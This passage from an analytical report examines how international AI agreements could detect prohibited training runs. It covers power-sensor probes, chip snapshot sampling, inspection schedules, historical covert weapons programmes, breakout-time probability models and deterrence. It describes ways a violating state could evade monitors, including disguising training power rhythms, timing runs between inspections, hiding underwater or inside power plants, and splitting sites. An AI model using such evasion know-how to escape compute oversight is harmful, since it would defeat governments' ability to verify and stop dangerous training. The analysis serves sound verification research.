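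When detection is based only on permitted work, monitors don't have to predict every disguise. In two earlier studies that Kimpson describes, classifiers trained on both permitted and prohibited work reached accuracies of 97 and 98 per cent, but detection fell sharply for some disguised training that was not in their training data, in one case to 43 per cent. However, an incomplete or corrupted recording of permitted work can undermine Kimpson's method, and he did not test it against an operator who adapts to the detector.

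Kimpson tested his system on one chip, using a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off sensors on thousands of chips at once, so monitors could probably ignore isolated alarms, but Kimpson's experiment can't show how well that would work.

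Size also matters because most proposed agreements would permit runs below the cap, whereas in the experiment any training counted as a violation. Monitors would therefore need to know how many FLOP a run had used as well as that training was taking place. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the work an operator declares with the total the sensors imply, and checking parts of the declared work by repeating them on secure chips. This is somewhat like nuclear material accounting, with unexplained computing time in place of missing uranium.

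At a known site, a working monitoring system could plausibly give warning within hours or days, because the instruments respond almost at once and most of the delay would come from checking the alarm. No comparable estimate is possible for a covert site, because monitors may not have identified a building to watch.

Few of the necessary tools were ready for use against a determined state in 2026, as the table shows.

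| Tool at a declared site | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Whether anyone has moved chips or switched them on | Usable now, and governments already monitor some private sites continuously |
| Security features in the chips | Which programs and models have run | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough against a hostile state |
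| Power and current sensors | Whether activity matches the declared work | Laboratory tests, including Kimpson's on a single chip |
| Devices that intercept network traffic | What data the chips exchange | Designs and proposals |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the operator described a run truthfully | Proposed, but still needs trusted hardware and ways to detect faked data |

The network row includes *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every difficulty they identified, and some of the external devices could be fitted to existing chips. But in 2025 they expected that operators could get around both the built-in and external tools until engineers made substantial progress,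 and tests published since then have been small.

An agreement that began with the tools of 2026 would have to rely heavily on inspectors and on shutting chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off, but it is much harder to confirm that a running chip is doing only permitted work. Until sensors improve, governments would have to choose between leaving many useful chips idle and accepting a greater risk that someone is misusing them.

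## How long it takes monitors to notice and be sure

Kimpson's probe flagged hidden training within about three seconds, but no government would act on a reading from one chip. The detection lag covers five steps: the violation produces a signal, someone collects it, an analyst recognises what it means, other evidence confirms it, and governments accept the finding.

### From a signal to an accepted finding

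A violation can begin without any signal. Chips that a state has left out of its declaration draw no power while they sit in a warehouse, and nothing about them changes on the day the agreement takes effect. Once running, they use electricity and give off heat, but the state can try to hide both. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that the state could build the data centre underground, place it inside a power plant, or pump the waste heat into a large body of water.

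Collecting the signal takes time too. A satellite needs to pass over in clear weather, and an employee who wants to report a violation needs to reach an inspector. A determined government could cut its employees off from the monitors, so *Verification methods* proposes regular face-to-face interviews with staff.

Monitors can also hold the evidence for a long time without recognising it. In about 2005 or 2006, American analysts searching satellite images of eastern Syria noticed a large, unexplained building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. It was a nuclear reactor under construction, but Syria had disguised its shape, and the images showed no cooling system or heavy power supply. The analysts were sure it was a reactor only after they obtained photographs of the interior in spring 2007.

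Baker separates finding a suspect site from resolving the suspicion, because the two tasks need different tools. Cheap methods can cover a whole country but raise many false alarms, so monitors save the slower, more reliable ones for the few places that look suspicious. Requiring independent sources to agree also reduces false alarms. If two unrelated methods each wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent sites, both will flag only 1 in 400 of them. Baker and colleagues describe their six ways of verifying an AI agreement as largely independent.

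Confirming a nuclear violation usually requires a visit. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement introduced after the agency's failure in Iraq, inspectors can ask to see any location in a country. But the state may reply that it can't provide access and offer a neighbouring location instead, and arguing about this takes time. Nuclear work may still leave traces. Syria cleared the al-Kibar site after Israel bombed it, yet inspectors found particles of processed uranium there in 2008. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If a state removed its chips before a visit, inspectors might find only an empty hall with a large power connection.

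Governments may hesitate even after a visit. The IAEA relies on national intelligence agencies for tips about hidden sites, but Baker notes that an accusation based only on such tips wouldn't be credible. An IAEA investigation can turn a tip into a finding that other countries trust. The IAEA can report a state simply for failing to show that it is complying, but it seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

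Governments are likely to want more evidence when the agreed response is harsher. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, so that each can destroy the other's if it detects a violation. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* lists quick and reliable detection as the first of three challenges for this arrangement. More reliable detection takes longer, because a leader will probably want another source before destroying most of a rival's computing power.

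### How long hidden weapons programmes stayed hidden

Past weapons programmes give a rough idea of how long monitors take to notice a covert programme and be sure of it. The dates of first suspicion in the table are approximate, because intelligence services seldom publish them and officials may later exaggerate how early they knew.

| Programme | Work began | First suspicion | Confirmed or made public | What revealed it |
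|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant | About 2000–01 | By mid-2002, possibly earlier | Public in August 2002; inspectors visited in February 2003 | An exile group's announcement, though US intelligence was apparently already watching |
| Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain | About 2006 | Probably within a year or so | Public in September 2009; inspectors visited in October | Western intelligence; Iran declared the plant days before Western leaders announced it |
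| Al-Kibar, Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2005–06 | Confirmed privately in spring 2007; public in April 2008 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Iraq's secret enrichment programme | About 1982 | During the 1980s, without finding the main sites | Summer 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector |
| The Soviet Union's expanded biological weapons programme | About 1973 | Mid-1970s | Confirmed privately in 1989; Russia admitted it in 1992 | A defector, ten years after a suspicious anthrax outbreak |

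The time from the start of work to public proof ranges from about two years for Natanz to nineteen for the Soviet programme, with a median of seven. Private suspicion came much sooner, within about four or five years at al-Kibar and within two or three in the Soviet case.

A government can also privately confirm a secret project long before others accept the finding. By mid-2007, American intelligence agencies had high confidence that al-Kibar was a reactor, but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. President Bush decided this didn't justify an attack, but Israel bombed the reactor that September. The United States published its evidence seven months later. The IAEA didn't conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor until May 2011, about four years after the photographs had convinced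 the Americans and Israelis.

The Soviet case took even longer. In April 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. The British and American governments then pressed Moscow in private, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

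Some of these lags are counted from a step that was not clearly prohibited at the time. Iran's inspection agreement did not then require it to report a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme began expanding before the treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975.

The table also has a selection bias, because it includes only programmes that someone found. If another has stayed hidden for twenty years, its lag is still growing but isn't counted, so the true average is longer than the recorded one. Even the programmes in the table may have had other sites that nobody found. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* recounts an argument that Fordow was probably one of many similar sites, because its planned capacity suited neither a commercial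 plant nor a military one on its own. On the other hand, the table leaves out schemes that never grew large enough to be famous because customs officers or spies stopped them early.

According to Baker, the weapons programmes behind the IAEA's known failures to find hidden sites all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. These programmes took many years, so monitors did not need to be quick.

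Five cases can't provide a probability for AI. Monitors now have far better satellite images than they did in the 1980s, and under an AI agreement people would be looking for violations from the first day. But a nuclear plant is exposed to monitors during years of construction, and a state that puts its chips in an existing building avoids much of that exposure. For a covert site that no insider reports, a lag of several years fits this record better than one of several weeks.

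### Waiting for the next inspection

At declared sites, part of the lag depends on the inspection schedule. If inspectors visit every D days and always catch a violation, one that starts at a random time waits D/2 days on average and D at most. If each visit has only a probability q of catching it, inspectors need 1/q visits on average, and the formula becomes:

average wait = D × (1/q − 1/2)

When q is one half, the average wait is 1.5 × D, three times as long as with perfect visits. The wait has no upper limit, because a violation can go undetected through any number of visits, but inspectors have about a 94 per cent chance of catching it within four.

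| Time between visits | Average wait if every visit catches it | Longest wait if every visit catches it | Average wait if half of visits catch it | Longest wait for four such visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 10.5 days | 4 weeks |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days | 4 months |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 4.5 months | 1 year |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 4 years |

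The last two columns assume that each visit is an independent chance of detection, which is often too optimistic. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main research centre. Iraq was doing secret work in other buildings there, but the inspectors had no authority to enter them. Doubling the number of visits would not have exposed that work. Likewise, AI inspectors who lack the instrument needed to recognise a prohibited run will miss it on every visit.

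A cheater would time a training run around inspections. If inspectors come exactly every 30 days, a three-week run that starts just after they leave and leaves no trace will always escape detection. If they came at random, still once every 30 days on average, they would have about a 50 per cent chance of arriving during those three weeks. The IAEA uses randomly timed inspections alongside its scheduled ones, though Baker notes that it normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. Under the Additional Protocol, it can give two hours' notice or less in some cases. A day's notice might give a cheater time to stop a training run, but probably not to move thousands of chips.

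The same arithmetic applies to interviews. If every engineer at a site meets an inspector twice a year, someone who is willing to talk but has no safe way to make contact waits three months on average. After any visit, analysts also have to check what the inspectors brought back. Heinonen estimated that this took at least two months for swabs from an Iranian plant.

### Checking a sample of chips

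Inspectors can catch a run after it has ended if the chips keep a record of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this and calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.)

Training splits a large model's weights across many chips, and in Shavit's system, software built into each chip copies the weights in its memory at random moments. The chip's owner stores these snapshots, and the chip or a trusted server keeps a hash of each one, a short code that in practice matches only that snapshot. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The owner must then provide training records that account for every snapshot, and inspectors test those records by repeating parts of the training on a computer both sides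 trust.

One chip with a snapshot from a prohibited run is enough to prove the violation. Suppose that an owner has C chips, each able to do *a* FLOP a day, and spreads a run of H FLOP over T days. The run then occupies at least H/(*a*T) chips. If each chip takes *f* snapshots a day and inspectors draw a new sample every M days, the chance that one random check finds a useful snapshot is about:

h = H/(*a*TC) × (1 − e^(−*f*M))

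The first part is the share of chips involved in the run, and the second is the chance that one of those chips has taken a snapshot. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need n checks over its whole length:

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − h)

In one of Shavit's examples, the owner has 100,000 H100s and the prohibited run takes 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 running constantly at about its peak 16-bit speed does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 1.47 million chip-days. Spread over a year, that is roughly 4,030 chips, or 4 per cent of the total. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so after a month about 95 per cent of the chips used in the run have at least one snapshot of it. Checking a chip at random therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance of finding such a snapshot. About 60 checks a year, or five a month, give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

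A cheater gains little by changing the run's length. Finishing in 30 days would take about 49,000 chips, nearly half the total, and five checks at the end of the month would catch the run about 96 per cent of the time. Using fewer chips for longer exposes each chip to more rounds of checks, so Shavit shows that it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

These are the probabilities of catching the run at all, possibly as late as a month after it ends. They apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before a run reached the limit does not prove that the owner continued past it. To get earlier warning, Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously. In the example, a threshold one-tenth as high requires about 600 checks a year.

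Monitors could also gain time by treating any unreported snapshot as a violation. If they checked one chip every six days, they would have about an 83 per cent chance of finding such a snapshot before the 30-day run finished. But a cheater could report the run honestly at first, claim that it would stay below the limit, and then continue past it.

The number of checks rises with the number of chips and falls with the size of the run. By the same formula, catching a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP anywhere among the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 would take about 15,000 checks a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 15 inspectors could do it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require 1.5 million checks a year and about 1,500 inspectors, more than five times the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Both estimates assume that the cheater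 uses every chip at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run needs 2.5 times as many chip-days, so inspectors could make fewer checks.

Checking serial numbers also helps to detect diversion. If a state moved 10,000 of its 100,000 declared chips to a covert site, inspectors who asked to see five random chips a month would have a 41 per cent chance of picking a missing one in the first month and an 88 per cent chance within four months. If it moved only 1,000, the chance would be about 45 per cent over a whole year. The owner might say that a missing chip had broken, so inspectors would need to see the broken ones too.

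The method can't find chips that were never on the list, and it works only if chips record their own activity securely. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary features, and that a state with unlimited physical access could probably defeat those features where they exist. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the chips for damage. Some chips would also need exemptions until monitors could reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The 90 per cent applies only to chips the owner lets inspectors monitor.

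### Does better monitoring delay the verdict?

Better instruments should shorten the early part of the lag, but Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, that they could also make governments harder to satisfy. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare any training run above a certain size in advance. To check compliance, monitors might ask for chip inventories, usage records and network traffic. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organises its research. Better analysis tools would extract more of these secrets, even from records collected years earlier.

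Daley thinks the fear of spying can create a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

His main example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections seemed necessary. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions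 about geology and construction. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests.

The example concerns whether governments can agree on a treaty, and Daley gives no case in which better monitoring made them slower to accept a violation. But his argument suggests that a government worried about spying might contest each request for access, which would delay confirmation, and that politicians might reject evidence that would once have been enough.

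A later missile dispute supports part of this. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and Russia began testing one that violated it in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014, but NATO as a whole did not endorse the accusation until December 2018. The allies took more than four years to agree publicly even though Baker counts the treaty's monitoring system among those with no known major failure. The United States withheld many details to protect its sources and did not publicly identify the missile until 2017. Secrecy probably lengthened the final step, but the United States was protecting its own secrets, whereas Daley is mostly concerned about those of the country under inspection.

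Western agencies had watched Fordow for years before the 2009 announcement, and they knew enough that Iran had little to gain by denying the plant existed. Inspectors were inside within about a month. Syria allowed one visit to al-Kibar and then refused further access, and the IAEA did not reach its conclusion until 2011. Much of that delay came from poor access rather than too much information.

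Daley's loop therefore seems more likely to weaken an agreement during negotiations than to delay a verdict once it is in force. It could still lengthen the lag indirectly, if governments secured a treaty by giving up access inspectors would later need. Even if better sensors don't make governments more demanding, they don't speed up diplomacy. Replacing a monthly visit with an instant alarm saves at most a month if each visit is reliable, while the allies in the missile dispute took 53 months to agree.

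Some of Daley's remedies would shorten the final steps. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and its consequences, and to set up a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity. He also recommends testing monitoring tools jointly before negotiating positions harden, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. An international group of scientists did similar work for nuclear tests over two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI. If the parties had already measured how often a sensor raises false alarms, they would have less to argue about when it signaled a possible breach.

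## Comparing breakout time with detection lag

Governments can stop a prohibited training run only if

detection lag + response time < breakout time

The comparison is easy with fixed numbers. A state that enters an agreement with 100,000 H100e already installed needs 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If monitors take two weeks to be sure and governments take ten more days to act, they stop the run five days before it would finish. If governments take three months to act, the run finishes first, even if monitors are sure on the first day.

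No single number can describe the detection lag for a covert site, because monitors might get a tip in the first month or find nothing for ten years. The condition therefore has to be stated as the probability that monitors are sure early enough for a response to work.

### The chance of staying undetected

Suppose monitors have the same small chance of reaching a confident finding in each month of a project. If that chance is 4 per cent, the violator has a 96 per cent chance of going undetected for one month and about an 82 per cent chance for five (0.96^5). Dividing the months into ever shorter intervals gives the formula e^(−rt) for the chance of going undetected for t months at a monthly detection rate r, where e is about 2.718. At low rates the two methods give almost the same answer.

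A covert project is easier to notice at some stages than at others. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) gives an extreme case, a data centre on the seabed with 100,000 H100e. This is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Finding such a site would be much harder once it was built, although the maintenance might still give it away. Each phase therefore needs its own rate, and multiplying the chances for three phases means adding their exponents:

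chance of finishing undetected = e^(−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + r₃t₃))

The sum in the brackets is the project's total exposure. The following example uses invented inputs to show how the calculation works. The project takes 26 months and the response takes three, so monitors must be sure by the end of month 23.

| Phase | Length | Detection rate | Total exposure | Exposure by month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
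| Acquiring chips | 12 months | 1% a month | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Building the site | 9 months | 3% a month | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Training | 5 months | 4% a month | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Whole project | 26 months | | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The probability that the run finishes undetected is e^(−0.59), or about 55 per cent. The probability that monitors detect it in time to stop it is 1 − e^(−0.47), or about 38 per cent. In the remaining 7 per cent of cases, they detect it during the last three months of the run, too late to stop it.

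This project takes 26 months, within the two-to-three-year target of the September 2026 proposal, and it still succeeds more often than not. A long breakout time helps only if monitors have a fair chance of noticing something during it. Two projects with different breakout times can also be equally risky for the violator. If the state built its site while it was still buying chips, it would finish in 17 months, but its exposure would be the same in both columns, and so would all three probabilities.

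Real detection rates are hard to estimate, but past cases suggest a range. The five secret weapons programmes in the historical record took a median of seven years to reach public proof, or about 0.8 per cent a month. At that rate throughout, the run in the example would finish undetected about 81 per cent of the time. Chip smuggling came to light faster. By Epoch AI's median estimate, public allegations covered a little over two-fifths of it by the end of 2025. If the typical chip had been in China for about a year by then, this implies a rate of 4 or 5 per cent a month. Epoch AI's assumption that a quarter of smuggling is discovered implies a little over 2 per cent. But a public allegation is weaker than a confident finding, and a government would probably hide its purchases better than private traders did.

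### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the chance that monitors detect the run in time when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same. In the original example, that chance was 38 per cent.

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate while acquiring chips | 34% | 45% |
| Detection rate while building | 28% | 52% |
| Detection rate while training | 35% | 42% |
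| Length of training | 31% | 49% |
| Response time | 41% | 30% |
| All three detection rates | 21% | 61% |

Construction matters most of any single phase because it has the largest exposure. Changing the length of the acquisition or construction phase has the same effect as changing its detection rate by the same factor. Training differs because the last three months of the project never count. Doubling the length of the training run adds five months that count, while doubling the detection rate during training helps only in the two months that already counted.

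Even an instant response would raise the chance of timely detection to only 45 per cent, because monitors in this example usually fail because they never become sure. Delays in confirming a suspicion have the same effect as a slow response. If the rates in the example described the first solid suspicion, and confirming it took another three months, the chance would fall to 30 per cent. It would fall to zero if governments waited for the kind of consensus that took years over Syria's reactor.

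These rankings depend on the invented inputs and could reverse for a very different project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5 per cent of existing compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Over ten years, a detection rate of only 2 per cent a month gives a 90 per cent chance of timely detection, whether the response takes three months or six.

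### Large fast sites and small slow ones

A violator with more chips finishes sooner but has a larger site to hide. Let C be the number of chips. For a run of a given size at constant utilisation, training time is proportional to 1/C. Suppose that the detection rate grows in proportion to C^b, where b describes how quickly a site becomes easier to find as it gets larger. The exposure during training is the rate multiplied by the time:

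exposure ∝ C^b × 1/C = C^(b − 1)

If b is greater than 1, exposure rises with the number of chips, so a small site and a slow run are safer for the violator. If b is less than 1, a large site and a fast run are safer. If b equals 1, size makes no difference.

The table applies this to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and shows the chance that monitors detect the site at some point during training. The detection rate, 3 per cent a month at a site of 10,000 H100e, is invented.

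| Chips | Length of run | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 8 years | 60% | 25% | 9% |
| 10,000 H100e | 9.6 months | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100,000 H100e | 29 days | 9% | 25% | 60% |

Nobody has measured b, but we can make a rough guess by counting the buildings inspectors would have to consider. Suppose they visit 20 data centres a month at random and recognise every violation they see. To find a site with 10,000 H100e, they would have to consider every data centre above 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 of these worldwide, so the detection rate would be 4 per cent a month. To find a site with 1,000 H100e, they would have to consider every data centre above 1 MW. There are between 1,325 and 30,000 of these, so the rate would be between 1.5 and 0.07 per cent a month. A tenfold cut in chips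 therefore lowers the rate by a factor of between about 3 and 60, which puts b between 0.4 and 1.8. We can't tell from this count which kind of site a violator would prefer.

The value of b probably also changes with size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get sharply harder below about 10,000 H100e, which suggests b is well above 1 around that size. At larger sizes, satellites can already pick out most sites that nobody is hiding, so extra chips may add less to the risk of detection and b could fall below 1. If so, a violator would be most exposed near 10,000 H100e and would choose a site well below or well above that size. Choosing a much smaller site is practical only if the cap is low, because a small site takes years to finish a large run.

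Response time gives the violator another reason to hurry, because if the run is shorter than the response time, detection during training is always too late, however visible the site is. When b is above 1, the riskiest run for the violator lasts b/(b − 1) times as long as the response, which is nine months if b is 1.5 and the response takes three months. A violator could reduce its risk by making the run either much longer or much shorter than this.

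The formula covers only training, but a larger site also takes longer to equip. Suppose that a state acquires 5,000 H100e a month, with a 1 per cent chance of detection in each month of acquisition, and that b is 0.5. Over acquisition and training together, monitors have a 27 per cent chance of detecting a project with 10,000 H100e and a 25 per cent chance of detecting one with 100,000. The chance is lowest, at 20 per cent, for a project with about 37,000.

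It could also divide its chips among several sites. Replacing one site of 100,000 H100e with ten sites of 10,000 gives monitors more sites to find, but each is harder to notice. If b is 1.5, the combined detection rate falls to about a third of the original, but if b is 0.5, it roughly triples. The turning point is again at 1. Baker and colleagues note that progress in training across many small clusters makes hidden clusters harder to find through inspections. MIRI is more confident about detection and considers it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a distributed operation from several detection methods at once. The formula also ignores the staff, suppliers and communications that the sites would share, which could lead monitors from one site to the others.

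### What the model assumes

The model adds up the detection rates from different sources. The 4 per cent rate during training might consist of 1 per cent from satellites, 1 per cent from purchase records and 2 per cent from insiders. Adding them is right only if escaping one source doesn't make a project more likely to escape the others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares layers of monitoring to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. But one disguise can defeat several methods. For example, a data centre inside a power plant could escape both utility records and satellites. If all three sources could catch only the same careless projects, the true rate would be nearer 2 per cent than 4.

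Successive months may not be independent either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter that covers a whole data centre and is outside the operator's control. Large training runs alternate between heavy computing and communication about once a second, and their method tests for that rhythm. The best disguise they tried, which varies the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute observations. If the observations were independent, almost every disguised run would be flagged within a day. But in the simulation, the test flagged 44 per cent of these runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Nearly all of the rest would never have been flagged, however long the test ran, because their rhythm happened to be of a kind that the disguise conceals well.

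Covert sites could differ from one another in the same way. Suppose that half of all projects in the worked example were hidden too well for monitors to find, and the other half were twice as easy to find as before. The average detection rates would be unchanged, but the chance of timely detection would fall from 38 to about 30 per cent. In general, when monitors don't know how well a site is hidden, a calculation based on the average rate overstates their chance of timely detection.

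Other assumptions could err in either direction. The model holds the detection rate constant within each phase, though an employee might report a project in its first week, or suspicion can build up over time. It assumes that the response takes a fixed time and always works. It also leaves out false alarms, and monitors who act on weaker evidence to raise their detection rate will accuse more innocent states.

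### Ways to widen the margin

Tighter control of chips lengthens the training run. If the state in the worked example gathered only half as many chips in its first 12 months, training would take ten months instead of five. At an unchanged detection rate, the chance of timely detection would rise from 38 to 49 per cent. But a smaller site is also harder to find. If b is 1, the detection rate during training halves and the chance of timely detection rises to only 41 per cent. If b is 2, that chance falls to 37 per cent. Chip limits are therefore most useful when monitors can still recognise the resulting smaller sites.

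Registering chips and sites before an agreement starts has a larger effect, because it removes the violator's head start. If a state has already hidden both its chips and a finished building, monitors can observe only the training phase and have an 8 per cent chance of detecting the run in time. The chance is 18 per cent if the state has the building but still needs chips, 30 per cent if it has the chips but no building, and 38 per cent if it has neither. On these inputs, a register of large buildings with strong power connections would improve detection more than a register of chips, though chip records are probably easier to collect and much easier to interpret.

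More frequent or better checks raise the detection rates. They are the most powerful option in the example, but they may require very large improvements. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run in time, the figure the IAEA uses when it wants a high level of detection, monitors would need to raise all three rates almost fivefold, to roughly 5, 15 and 20 per cent a month. Extra visits to declared sites would help little, because the run's chips are elsewhere.

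At a declared site, better instruments could reduce the detection lag from weeks to hours. In a study by Kimpson and colleagues, a simulated meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in a single five-minute observation, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In small-scale tests, the best disguise required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result, which would lengthen a 29-day run to about 56 days. However, the study had no measurements from a real data centre. An operator could also smooth out the signal with an energy store between the chips and the meter, unless monitors put a second meter between the store and the chips.

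Such equipment also has to be built before it can shorten detection lag. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying what data centres do appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. Verification would require purpose-built hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, for checking sensitive data. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for the technology in *AI 2040*.

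Preparing responses in advance shortens the response time, which is the other term in the condition. This adds at most seven percentage points in the worked example, but at a declared site it can determine whether the run is stopped in time. If monitors need one day to be sure of a violation and the run takes 29, a response that takes three months comes too late, while an agreed right to cut the power within a week would stop the run three weeks before it finished. Published plans give little detail on responses. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what should follow.

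Monitors could also gain time after the run by keeping its results inside the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes a traffic recorder that would let auditors check afterwards what had entered or left a data centre. The recorder is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undisclosed work. If that succeeded, a finished model would still be inside a monitored site when an audit found it, and governments could act.

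At a covert site, governments therefore gain most from denying the violator a head start and finding more independent ways to detect the site. At a declared site, instruments might trigger an alarm within a day, so governments gain most from deciding in advance who can switch off the power and on what evidence.

### When a moderate chance of detection deters

A 38 per cent chance of stopping a violation sounds poor, but it may be enough to prevent the attempt. Let p be the chance that governments stop the run in time. Let G be what the violator gains by finishing, and L what it loses if governments stop it, both compared with keeping to the agreement. Cheating has a negative expected value if

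p × L > (1 − p) × G

The loss has to be about 1.7 times the gain at 38 per cent, nine times the gain at 10 per cent, and only a ninth of the gain at 90 per cent. If governments would also impose the full penalty after a late discovery, the loss in the worked example needs to be only 1.4 times the gain.

Penalties deter only if states can avoid them by complying. Suppose monitors wrongly accuse a compliant state in 5 per cent of cases over the same period, and governments punish it as severely as a violator. Because compliant states also risk punishment, the loss from punishment has to be 1.9 times the gain from violating, instead of 1.7 times, to deter a violation. Lowering the standard of proof to catch more violators could therefore weaken deterrence if it produced many false accusations.

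The argument works best against a cautious state. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* assumes a "covert adversary", which accepts monitoring and exploits every gap that doesn't carry a high risk of detection, but loses if monitors catch it cheating even once. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender loses after a single successful attack. Against this adversary, monitors can leave some violations hard to detect, as long as the adversary can't tell which ones are safe to attempt.

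Deterrence also reduces the number of attempts, an effect that detection rates alone don't measure. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the risk of an undetected nuclear breakout by multiplying the rate at which states secretly attempt one by the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed, so halving either halves the risk. A monitoring system that would miss more than half of all violations could still be worthwhile if it deterred most governments from trying.

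However, a government's decision to cheat depends on how likely it believes detection to be. It may cheat despite a high chance of being caught if it overestimates its own secrecy, or comply with a weak monitoring system if it overestimates the monitors. If it suspects that a rival is already cheating, complying also looks more dangerous, so its gain from cheating grows while its chance of detection stays the same.

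The largest difficulty is how much a state might gain by cheating. A state that cheats on a limit of a few thousand chips for commercial advantage might fear sanctions that would cost it several times what it stood to earn. A government that expected its model to give it a decisive advantage over every rival might also expect that nobody could punish it once the run was finished. In that case, only the prospect of being stopped in time would deter it. If it valued success at ten times what it would lose by being stopped, then to deter it, monitors would need a 91 per cent chance of detecting the run in time.

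## What follows when the run finishes before it is detected

A government that expects monitors to catch it may still cheat if it thinks nobody will do much about it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in *After Detection – What?* (1961), when most of the debate over a proposed nuclear test ban was about how to detect explosions. He argued that even very good inspections won't deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

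In a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Fred Iklé divided the possible consequences of a violation into four groups: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because he thought people forget so quickly. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sanctions would work better on cautious states than on adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect interests it cared about more.

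Iklé also doubted that restoring the old military balance would deter anyone. If the violator escapes detection, it gains an advantage, and if it is caught, it is no worse off than before the agreement. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the deterrence condition p × L > (1 − p) × G, a response that only restores the balance makes the loss L very small, roughly what the agreement was worth to the violator. Cheating is then worthwhile unless detection is nearly certain. Iklé concluded that the injured countries must be visibly ready to go further, and to accept higher military spending and the risk of an arms race.

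With AI, even restoring the old situation may be impossible once the prohibited model exists.

### What the violator has and what it still lacks

Once the run is finished, the violator can copy the weights onto portable drives and have them in several cities within a day. Bombing the data centre a week later would destroy the chips but not the model, whereas bombing it during the run would have prevented the model from existing.

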